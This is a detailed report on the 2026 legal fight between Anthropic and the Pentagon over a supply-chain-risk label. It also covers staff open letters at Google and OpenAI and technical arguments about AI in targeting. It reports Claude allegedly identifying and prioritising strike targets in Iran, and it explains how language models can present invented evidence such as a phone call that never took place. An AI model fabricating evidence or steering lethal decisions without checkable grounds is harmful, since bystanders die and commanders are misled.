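| Latest ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

On 26 March Lin issued an injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under Section 3252 while the California case went on. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to change suppliers by ordinary means. The government had already retreated from Hegseth's post. Its lawyers told Lin, among other things, that military contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law-firm note on the case. The government appealed in April, but both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the Washington court had ruled.

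On 8 April 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior military officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

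Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Amodei had cited similar unpredictability as his reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If unpredictability makes a model too risky for the Pentagon's supply chain, it should also count against letting any laboratory's model choose whom to kill.

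In August, Lin decided the California case for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for protected speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied Section 3252, which is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that argues openly about its contract. The whole case for the designation rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced it. Michael said in the memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

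Lin also considered how officials had behaved since. Michael had nearly closed a deal with Anthropic, which he had just called an unacceptable threat. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it, according to news reports. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Associated Press, in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), expected the government to fight the ruling.

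A month later, in September, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority read "manipulate" to include any skilful control of a product. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the point that Anthropic cannot alter an installed copy, they said that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. They also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

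Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint.

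The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, the narrower law. The courts do disagree about why the government acted. Lin attributed the action to Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas attributed it to the company's refusal to sign. Neither court ruled on whether AI systems should be allowed to kill.

Henderson's warning is the part that matters most for staff at other laboratories. Every developer shapes its models in training, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover all of them. Anthropic stood out because it was willing to enforce a limit the Pentagon disliked. A laboratory that does what its staff ask and keeps a red line in its contract is now at much greater risk of being excluded from defence work than one that only publishes principles, as Google did in 2018.

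On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with contractors' other customers.

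### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The military was already using Claude in operations while the lawyers argued about future uses. The Pentagon began using it this way in 2024, according to the appeals judges' April order, which is reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Much less is certain about its use in particular operations.

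The first is the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company raised concerns about Claude's role in the raid with Palantir, the defence software company through which the military used Claude. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about a sensitive operation, and took this as a sign that Anthropic might one day disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or thought the task might be wrong. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify any step that anyone took to stop Claude's use. What Claude did in the raid is not public.

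The war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation, so Claude was still on the Pentagon's systems. The fullest account of its use in the war is second-hand. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), five rights organisations cite a Washington Post report of 4 March that Claude, inside the Maven Smart System, identified, suggested and prioritised hundreds of targets and supplied their coordinates. Maven, which Google left in 2019, had by the time of the war grown from a project for labelling drone footage into a targeting system.

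Officials have confirmed less. According to Fox News, the military acknowledged using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that people made the final decisions. Anthropic told Lin that a senior US official had acknowledged Claude's use in Iran. None of this shows how many of Claude's suggestions led to strikes, how often they were wrong, or how long anyone spent checking them.

### The objection that the line is in the wrong place

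The five organisations filed their brief in June and supported neither side. They argued that Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing a future use of Claude while ignoring how it is already being used. Anthropic's terms would prohibit a weapon with no person in the loop, but would allow a system in which Claude proposes a target and an officer approves it seconds later, with no time to find a mistake.

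Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses that Anthropic supports, and the only weapons he objected to were those that take people out of the loop entirely. His red line on these weapons guarantees that someone has the authority to stop an attack, but neither of the two red lines guarantees the time or information that human control also requires. Ramasamy's declaration says that the government version of Claude is instructed to assume that its users are acting under lawful authority, so officers should not count on the model to question a doubtful target.

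The groups' evidence about Iran does not establish their conclusion that nobody could have reviewed the targets properly. They infer this from the pace of the war, in which US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,750 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than one a minute. But officers can work in parallel and prepare targets in advance. A hundred reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent well over an hour on each target. Only the Pentagon's records could show whether anyone reviewed the targets carefully, or at all.

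The worst strike the groups describe hit a girls' school on the first day and killed 175 people, nearly all of them children aged seven to 12. A preliminary US investigation found that an American missile had struck the school, reportedly because the targeting data were out of date. The groups do not show that Claude had any part in choosing the school, but the case still supports their argument because it shows how a strike can go wrong even when people make the final decisions. An officer relying on old data can approve the wrong target, and a model that accurately summarises the same data will only make the mistake look better supported.

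They also claim that AI can save time only if forces skip the checks that the law of war requires, but this is too strong. Software can shorten the search through satellite images and intercepted signals, leaving officers more time to examine what it finds. Commanders may not use the time that way, however. Hegseth's AI strategy states that "speed wins", and he has called some rules of engagement stupid.

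Anthropic could have asked for a stricter limit, such as a contract term requiring that an officer see the original evidence and have a minimum time to examine it. It could not have checked whether the military complied, but that was also true of its existing red lines. The Pentagon was the larger obstacle. It had refused two limits on things it said it did not plan to do, so it would very likely have rejected one on how it was already choosing targets in Iran. Lin ruled in August without deciding whether that use was lawful.

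## The open letters of Google and OpenAI staff in February 2026

While Anthropic argued with the Pentagon over Claude, officials were asking Google and OpenAI for the same unrestricted terms, and xAI had already accepted them. Anthropic's red lines would make little difference if another laboratory supplied a model without them. In the last days before Hegseth's 27 February deadline, staff at Google and OpenAI tried to stop their employers from supplying such a model.

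### "We Will Not Be Divided"

An open letter by Google and OpenAI staff was online by 26 February. The signers call Hegseth's two threats against Anthropic retaliation for the company's red lines. They ask the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to continue refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people autonomously without human oversight. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* points out that the signers did not want a complete break with the military.

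The letter is short and contains no technical argument, such as Amodei's that the models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The signers took the case for both limits as given and wrote about the Pentagon's bargaining with the companies. They accused it of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

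Their evidence for this was a press report of 23 February, not inside knowledge of the talks. The phrase "continue to refuse" also overstated how much Google had refused. In a message to colleagues that week, Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, cited reports that Google had already agreed to "all lawful purposes" for the Pentagon's unclassified work. Google could still refuse those terms only on classified networks.

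### The fear of refusing alone

An example with invented numbers makes the signers' argument easier to assess. Suppose the Pentagon offers two laboratories the same unrestricted contract and is willing to buy from both. The contract is worth 10 to each, but lost staff, damaged reputation and the executives' own misgivings reduce that by 4, to 6. If both refuse, the Pentagon gives in and signs contracts that keep the red lines, worth 8 to each. A laboratory that refuses alone gets nothing. These values fit the situation the signers described.

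| | The rival refuses | The rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Value of refusing | 8 | 0 |
| Value of accepting | 6 | 6 |

Both laboratories do best if both refuse. But if *p* is the chance that the rival refuses, refusing is worth 8*p* on average, which is better than accepting only when *p* is above three quarters. If each laboratory thinks the other has a 70% chance of refusing, both will accept the terms.

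The threats against Anthropic made refusal even harder. If a laboratory that refuses alone also risks a designation that lowers its payoff by 8, refusing is worth 8*p* − 8(1 − *p*), and *p* has to exceed seven eighths for refusal to be the better choice.

Better information can solve this problem, as the signers hoped, but only if the executives care enough about the red lines. If the loss from accepting were 1 instead of 4, accepting would be worth 9 whatever the rival did, and a laboratory would accept even if it knew that the other was going to refuse.

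Google's executives could also learn from the signatures what some OpenAI staff wanted, though this was weak evidence of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would do. The signatures may have mattered more as a sign that accepting would harm a laboratory. If likely resignations raised that harm from 4 to 6, a laboratory would need only a better than even chance of its rival refusing to justify refusing too. However, the signers did not threaten to resign in the letter, so executives had to guess how many would leave.

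xAI was a larger difficulty, because the 8 in the table assumes that the Pentagon gives in when both laboratories refuse, and by then the Pentagon had an agreement to run Grok on classified networks. If officials thought Grok good enough, Google and OpenAI could refuse together and still lose the business. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied its model anyway, but thinks Google might have built a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown its independence earlier. That coalition would have included three of the four frontier laboratories that signed Pentagon contracts in 2025.

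For the Pentagon, playing suppliers against each other is ordinary purchasing. It stops any one company from dictating terms, and taxpayers usually benefit. The signers' complaint is strong because the companies were competing over limits on killing and surveillance, and the people harmed by a concession are not party to the contract.

Altman told OpenAI staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, he announced a Pentagon contract that he said contained those red lines.

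### Who signed

The organisers said that they worked for neither company and had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that signers were current employees but let them withhold their names from the public, so outsiders cannot check the anonymous signatures themselves. About half of the signers were anonymous when the total passed 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

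The first signature counts appear in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios, 2026), from the evening of 26 February, and *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter* (Silberling, 2026), from the next day. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (Mr Branding, 2026) gives exact figures for 28 February, and The New American gives them for Monday 2 March. The last dated total is in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026).

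| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | over 160 | over 40 | over 200 | Axios |
| 27 February | over 300 | over 60 | over 360 | Silberling |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 | Mr Branding |
| 2 March | 691 | 96 | 787 | The New American |
| 10 March | not given | not given | nearly 900 | Nolan |

The final number of signatories is uncertain. TechRadar's undated article *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts it at "nearly a thousand", without a breakdown.

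Between 28 February and 2 March, the number of signatories rose by 118 at Google and by three at OpenAI. OpenAI had just announced its contract, so its staff could no longer ask the company to hold out. Most of its employees who were willing to sign may also have done so already.

The 691 Google signers were about 0.35% of the nearly 200,000 people who worked for its parent company, Alphabet. The 96 at OpenAI were about 2% of a staff of roughly 4,500. Both shares are well below the roughly 5% of Google's full-time staff who signed the Maven letter. The Google figure probably understates support among the people whose work mattered to the Pentagon, because most Alphabet employees do not help build Gemini. The number of signers who did is unknown.

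### The petition to Jeff Dean

Some of the people who built Gemini signed a separate, internal petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. Dean had supported Anthropic's position and had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The signers asked him to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed their red lines, according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*. Those red lines were surveillance of American citizens with Gemini and autonomous weapons without human oversight.

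Turner wrote the petition, and a few friends helped collect signatures. On 26 February he had posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel urging the industry to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. Turner approached them privately because he understood that Google disapproved of organising openly in large channels.

By his count, about 250 people in DeepMind and Google Research signed within a day or two. The New York Times reported "more than 100", and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* repeats that figure. The newspaper probably had an early count, since people were still signing that week. Even the lower figure is substantial for a research organisation, and is about half the number who signed DeepMind's letter in 2024.

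Turner wanted DeepMind's staff to know that they were not alone, much as the open letter was meant to let each company know where the other's staff stood. But he did not think a mass threat to resign would work. If several senior people threatened to leave, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could offer the most senior ones retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. Once a few accepted, the rest would doubt that anyone else was serious and would stay too. Employees would then have the same problem as the laboratories, with each afraid to act alone.

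Turner therefore looked for one person whose departure alone would hurt Google, and chose Dean. This avoided the coordination problem but made the plan depend on what one executive was willing to risk. Turner also asked signers to keep the petition private, so it could reassure people at OpenAI only because the press found out about it.

The limit on surveillance protected only Americans because Turner wanted it to match Anthropic's. He later regretted this, writing that it was "too small of an ask" and that he had given up part of what he wanted before negotiations began. The contract language he drafted in March gave people outside the United States more protection. Matching Anthropic's demand would have made it harder for the Pentagon to play the two companies off against each other. But the limit was odd for a laboratory headquartered in London, since it left many of the people building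 Gemini without protection from surveillance that used it.

### The statement by worker groups

On 27 February unions and campaign groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published their first joint statement. They asked the companies' executives to "reject the Pentagon's advances" and to disclose their contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and its border and immigration agencies. They called on Congress to regulate the use of AI for violence and mass surveillance. Their warning about surveillance covers "our communities", both "here and abroad", and so includes the people whom the petition to Dean left out. The full text is in Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026).

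Amazon and Microsoft are major investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, and they rent cloud computing to the government. The groups asked their employers to refuse the Pentagon's terms whether the contract was their own or belonged to a laboratory they had invested in.

Some of the groups wanted much more than Anthropic did. In a separate statement that day, the Alphabet Workers Union (2026) said that tech companies "should not be in the business of war", as the Maven protesters had argued in 2018. It also complained that workers could not find out whether their work contributed to military applications.

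It is hard to tell how many employees backed the joint statement. Futurism's *Thems The Brakes* reports that the groups represent over 700,000 workers, but that number seems to include the whole membership of the Communications Workers of America, a union that organises in many other industries. The statement carries the names of organisations rather than individuals, so it is weaker evidence of what AI engineers think than a few hundred verified signatures.

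On 30 March several of the same groups and some new ones asked Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data without a warrant, and to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Such a law would bind xAI as well as Google and OpenAI, so no company would have to fear that a rival would accept what it refused.

Meta and xAI staff took no part in these appeals. "We Will Not Be Divided" was a letter from Google and OpenAI employees, and no group from Meta or xAI signed the joint statement. Press coverage of the letters mentions no separate public protest at either company. Staff may have objected privately, but there was no public opposition at xAI, whose agreement did most to weaken everyone else's position.

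Founders, engineers, investors and executives circulated another appeal, *An Open Letter to the Department of War and Congress*, after Hegseth announced the designation. They argued that the government should not punish a company for declining changes to a contract, and that it would normally buy from a competitor instead. Signing the letter did not require agreeing with Anthropic about autonomous weapons.

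### What the letters left out

The staff of Google and OpenAI objected to killing "without human oversight" but did not define oversight. A person who can only halt what Directive 3000.09 calls an operator-supervised weapon is overseeing it in the ordinary sense of the word, so a laboratory could arguably help build one and still meet the staff's demand. The worker groups used the same phrase, but also warned of drones that kill "without the approval of any human". A rule against such drones would be stricter, because a person would have to approve each attack.

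Even the stricter rule would allow decision support, as Anthropic's red lines do. The worker groups' call to reject the Pentagon's advances might cover decision-support systems, but neither their statement nor the demands in the open letter and the petition mention them. Yet decision support was the most immediate military use. The war on Iran began while people were still signing, and Claude reportedly helped select targets in it.

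The word "domestic" leaves another gap. Most target lists begin with intelligence about people abroad, so a laboratory that refuses only to help surveil Americans can still supply the model used to find, identify and rank foreigners for attack.

Critics outside the companies wanted more. Shanahan ruled out language models for fully autonomous weapons and added in the same post that frontier models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", a warning that also covers decision support. Nicole Van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called Anthropic's standards "a bare minimum of responsible conduct", Bloomberg Government reported.

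The demands were kept narrow so that people who accept most military work and people who reject all of it could sign the same letter within days, and so that executives could not easily dismiss the position as extreme when a rival's chief executive already held it. But the signers did not ask for any way to check whether the Pentagon kept to the limits. On a classified network, neither they nor their employers would probably find out if it broke them. For that reason, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai in April to refuse all classified AI work, Quartz (2026) reported.

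## The court briefs and their technical argument against autonomous killing

In the February letters, staff at Google and OpenAI stated their red lines without arguing for them. On 9 March 2026, hours after Anthropic sued the Pentagon, 37 people at the two companies gave their reasons in an amicus brief, a court filing by people who are not parties to a case but offer relevant knowledge. Their central claim, which Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes, is that even the most capable AI at the time could not be trusted to choose and kill targets on its own.

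### Who signed and what they asked for

The figure of 37 signatories comes from Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. Two weeks later, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) gave the number as "nearly 50". The brief itself lists 37 names, 19 from OpenAI and 18 from Google. Most are engineers or researchers, though a few work in sales or community roles. The best known is Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Less than two weeks earlier, a petition by Alex Turner, who also signed the brief, had asked Dean to stop any deal that crossed its red lines.

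They all signed in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit either company. Microsoft filed a brief in its own name and asked only for a pause and a negotiated settlement. The OpenAI signers argued against their employer's commercial interest, since OpenAI had just won a Pentagon contract as Anthropic lost its own. Google's interest was mixed. It competes with Anthropic, but Anthropic's disclosure statement, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, names it as an affiliate.

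*OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the signers backed Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order, which would suspend the designation while the court considered the case. They argued that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and bought from another company, and that punishing Anthropic instead would discourage researchers from openly discussing the risks of AI and hurt American competitiveness. They also described developers' own limits as a safeguard for as long as no public law provides one. However, they did not insist that contracts be used for this, and acknowledged that there were "various ways to establish these guardrails".

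Alex Irpan, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, takes much the same view of the contract in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*. He accepts that the government may refuse a supplier's restrictions and drop a contract it dislikes, but he objects to the designation, which he calls "irrational and way too big of an overreach". He had considered that signing might affect his career, and decided there was little point in building up professional standing if he never used it for something he believed in.

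A technical argument was useful in a retaliation case because the government had treated Anthropic's refusal as a reason to distrust the company. The refusal looks more like ordinary engineering caution than hostility if researchers at rival laboratories share the worry behind it.

### What the court did with the briefs

Judge Lin accepted the brief on 12 March along with four others. In *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (Lin, 2026), she told the parties to respond in their own filings to any points these briefs raised. Two weeks later she suspended the designation.

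Google and OpenAI employees filed another brief in June, when Anthropic asked for a final ruling. Briseño (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* that they again warned of the risks of using autonomous lethal weapons without human oversight. This time they supported Anthropic's argument that the government had acted arbitrarily, a ground on which US courts can strike down an agency's decision.

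In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the designation arbitrary, but there is no clear sign that either staff brief influenced her. Her ruling cites the sworn declaration of Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, when it describes how language models go wrong. Courts generally treat an amicus brief as argument, not evidence. Lin could also rule on retaliation, fair procedure and the wording of the statute without deciding how well a model can choose targets, so no judge has tested the staff's technical argument.

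### Four ways the systems fail

The signers first argue that AI systems fail in conditions unlike their training. Developers train a system on examples and usually measure it on further examples of the same kind, so a score of 99% applies only to conditions like those in the examples. War keeps producing new conditions, such as smoke, snow, an unfamiliar vehicle, or fighters who have changed out of uniform, and an enemy will also create them on purpose.

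Project Maven's classifier improved quickly in its first field trial because analysts watching the same video could tell the developers what was wrong. If an autonomous weapon hits the wrong truck, it won't be corrected until someone examines the wreck.

The signers also doubt that an AI system can weigh an objective against harm to bystanders as a person can. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. To apply that rule, a commander has to estimate who is near the target, judge how much the target matters that day, and compare the two. A language model can write an assessment that reads like a military lawyer's, but it may lack the facts the assessment depends on. A bridge that enemy tanks are about to cross is a valuable target, but destroying it gains little if their commander is negotiating a surrender, and the people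 who know about the talks may not have written anything down.

Better information would resolve part of this objection, but not the part about responsibility, because a model cannot face a court martial for recklessly killing a family the way a commander can.

Another failure is specific to language models. They generate plausible text even when they have no evidence for it, so their output can include confidently worded falsehoods. If an analyst asks whether a house is in military use, the model's summary might include an intercepted phone call that never took place, and the invented call would look just like the real ones.

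Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that such systems are often only 50% accurate. No single figure can describe every model and task, and hers should not be taken as a measurement of how accurately current models perform at targeting. She argues more usefully that invented facts are as dangerous in decision support as in an autonomous weapon, so a debate about red lines can distract from that danger.

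False confidence is worse than ordinary error because it defeats an obvious safeguard, which is to fire only when the system is very sure. Suppose a commander considers killing a civilian 20 times as bad as letting a combatant go. If *p* is the chance that the target is a combatant, firing makes sense only when

*p* > 20 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above about 95%. A system that reports 97% passes the test. If it is right 97% of the time when it reports that figure, the commander will kill about one civilian for every 32 combatants. If it is right only 80% of the time, the commander will kill one for every four, and the number on the screen will be the same.

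Finally, operators and developers often cannot see why a model reached an answer. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and engineers can read few of them as rules. They can ask the model to explain itself, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match the process that produced the answer.

The government agrees with the signers that frontier models are hard to inspect. At the July hearing, its lawyer, James Harlow, told Lin that frontier AI was "a bit of a black box", according to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Harlow said the Pentagon has to trust its suppliers because a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but cannot do the same with a frontier model. This opacity also makes it hard for an engineer to certify a model for killing, or to find the cause of a wrong strike and be sure it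 has been fixed.

The developer knows even less on a classified network. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but according to Lin's ruling, Anthropic cannot see the scores. The people best able to recognise a pattern of failures might therefore never hear about those failures.

According to the four claims, engineers cannot predict a system's errors and correct them before fielding it. Because death is permanent, no one can undo a mistaken strike afterwards. The moment before firing is therefore the last chance to catch a mistake, which is why the signers want a person to decide before a weapon fires at a human being.

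That conclusion also assumes that the person can catch the mistakes. An officer who sees only the model's summary cannot tell that the model invented an intercepted call mentioned in it. To find out, the officer needs access to the original recordings and time to listen to them. The technical argument therefore supports human control in which the person can check the evidence, rather than a rule that only requires someone to press a button.

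### How a 99% accurate system can be mostly wrong

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the reviewer. A system scans 10,000 people in a town, 50 of whom are combatants, and correctly classifies 99% of the combatants and 99% of everyone else.

If a system screens 10,000 people, 50 of whom are combatants, and classifies 99% of each group correctly, it flags about 50 combatants and about 100 other people. Non-combatants so outnumber combatants that about two-thirds of the flags are wrong, even though the system misclassifies only 1% of the people it screens.

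Now suppose a person reviews every flag before anyone fires, and for simplicity never rejects a correct one.

| Review | Combatants still flagged | Others still flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | two in three |
| Careful: rejects 90% of false flags | 50 | 10 | one in six |
| Hurried: rejects 30% of false flags | 50 | 70 | seven in twelve |

With the hurried reviewer, most of the people approved for attack are still not combatants, even though a human approved every name. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could clear the list of 150 in 50 minutes. At ten minutes a name, it would take 25 hours, so a commander who wants results the same day has to find more reviewers or accept worse review. Tech Justice Law and its allies feared that something close to the hurried case was happening in Iran when they told the court that a ban on full autonomy "does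 not go far enough".

Even careful review leaves ten people wrongly marked to be killed, and a real reviewer would also reject some correct flags. If five of the 50 combatants went free as a result, a full accounting would have to include the soldiers or civilians they might kill the next day.

Where the system is used matters as much as the software. If the same system scans 10,000 people along a front line and half of them are combatants, it flags 4,950 correctly and 50 wrongly, so only one flag in a hundred is wrong. Autonomy is much easier to defend there than in the town. A laboratory that quotes one accuracy figure for both places tells a commander very little about how many flags will be wrong in either.

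A second machine could in principle replace the reviewer. If it were also 99% accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would reduce the 100 false flags to about one, fewer than the careful reviewer leaves. In practice, two systems often make the same mistakes. If a man carrying a long pipe looks like a man carrying a rocket launcher, two classifiers trained on similar footage will probably both flag him. A person looking at the same blurred frame may make the same mistake, so a different kind of evidence, such as a report from an observer on the ground, helps most.

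### Whether people do better

Soldiers also kill the wrong people. Heller (2023) argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and is immune to fear and anger. Decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists, and Heller thinks machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than people do.

Other defenders of autonomous weapons argue that they save lives, which is also the US government's position as Cherry (2021) describes it. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, warns that most proposed restrictions are well meant but often ill informed, and likely to put more lives at risk. He is writing about weapons used by experienced operators who know the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*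 (2025) describes today's autonomous weapons as already a step towards less brutal warfare.

Autonomous weapons should be judged against how people actually perform. If troops in some situation kill two bystanders for every ten combatants and a machine kills one, then a rule against using the machine leads to more bystander deaths. Anyone who wants people to make the decision needs a human error rate for comparison, and armies seldom publish one.

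But the signers want to add a person to the machine, so the machine alone should be compared with the machine plus a reviewer. In the example, even the hurried reviewer spares 30 people. A reviewer does harm only by rejecting correct flags or by taking so long that the target escapes or attacks. Heller's point about psychology also applies here, because a frightened, exhausted officer is likely to hurry. That is a reason to give reviewers better conditions, and perhaps to let the machine act alone where nobody can provide them. Heller's forecast also concerns future weapons, while the signers wrote about the systems of March 2026, so both could be right.

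Human reasoning is also opaque, as a defender of autonomous weapons might point out. But investigators can question a pilot about a decision, and one pilot's blind spot does not affect every aircraft in the fleet at once.

### Missiles already in the air

A missile flying at 700 metres a second, first detected 20 kilometres away, arrives in under half a minute, so a rule that an officer must examine the evidence and approve each shot would leave a ship undefended. Irpan wants no fully autonomous weapons but makes an exception for this case, where the choice is to shoot the missile down automatically or "fail to react in time at all".

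The exception fits the signers' argument. A missile has nobody aboard, so there are no lives at the target to weigh against the ship. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at that speed, so the proportion of false alarms stays low, as on the front line in the example. Most false alarms waste an interceptor but kill nobody. The operator can also decide beforehand when to switch the system on and which part of the sky it covers.

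Automatic fire is harder to justify when the target may have people aboard. An approaching aircraft may have a crew, or may be an airliner that has strayed off course. A false alarm then kills people, so the case for automatic fire depends on how well the system can tell aircraft from missiles.

Lack of time alone should not justify the exception. Armies can speed up almost any fight by automating it, and each side could then say that the other's speed had left its officers no time to think. Irpan's version avoids this problem because it applies only when a weapon is already on its way. It would not excuse using a drone to attack people on the ground just because a human pilot would be slower.

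### Weapons software that is not a language model

The signers work on some of the world's largest general-purpose models, but an autonomous drone may run only a small image classifier, and a missile may home in on a radar signal with no learned software. An engineer who builds such weapons could fairly say that people who train chatbots know little about how these weapons work.

Some of the technical claims still apply to a small classifier, which can fail on images unlike its training set and whose developers may struggle to explain a particular label. It does not invent phone calls, but it can give a wrong label a high score, which misleads a commander in the same way. It does not weigh military advantage against civilian harm, so a person has to do that before launch, and different people may be near the target by the time of impact.

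The claims apply much less to a simple weapon with a narrow job. Engineers can test a seeker that recognises one radar signal against a large sample of the signals it is likely to encounter, and can usually explain its errors. A commander can then limit it to an area of open sea where the only likely targets are warships. The claims apply most strongly to general-purpose models, which can do so many things that testers will never try most of them.

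Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former director, wrote in a post that language models should not be used in fully autonomous weapons, the same conclusion the signers reached about the models they build. In the post, which Bloomberg Government quoted, he also called over-reliance on frontier models at this stage "a recipe for catastrophe". His opinion carries particular weight because he had championed military AI. He ruled out only language models and has no general objection to software in the kill chain.

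### How much better the systems would have to be

The signers limited their claim to the best systems available in March 2026, and Shanahan limited his to the language models that existed when he made it. Laboratories have since released much stronger models, so neither statement is enough to establish what the models of December 2026 can do. Anyone who still relies on these statements needs newer tests.

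To match the careful reviewer in the worked example, the software would have to improve tenfold and flag no more than about one non-combatant in 1,000. To be 95% confident that a system is that good, testers would need about 3,000 trials on non-combatants without a single false flag. A system with a true rate of one in 1,000 would still get through that many trials without an error about one time in 20. To show a rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 such trials.

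The Pentagon could probably run that many trials for a drone that hunts radar vehicles in a desert. Testing whether a system can tell fighters from civilians in a town would be much harder, because testers often cannot establish who really was a fighter. Trial results also mean little if conditions change, and an enemy has good reason to change them. Stronger models may be harder to confuse and less prone to invent facts, but a commander cannot use a better average score to predict which unfamiliar situation will make the system fail.

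Somebody must also decide what error rate is acceptable. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief on the government's side in April. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, summarises its position that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the government. The institute has a point about the acceptable error rate. Engineers can estimate that a weapon will kill one bystander for every five combatants, but their training gives them no special authority to say whether a military aim justifies those deaths. An elected government has a better claim to decide, provided it has an honest estimate. The staff's knowledge matters most for supplying that estimate and for warning the government when nobody has one.

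### "Not yet" and "never"

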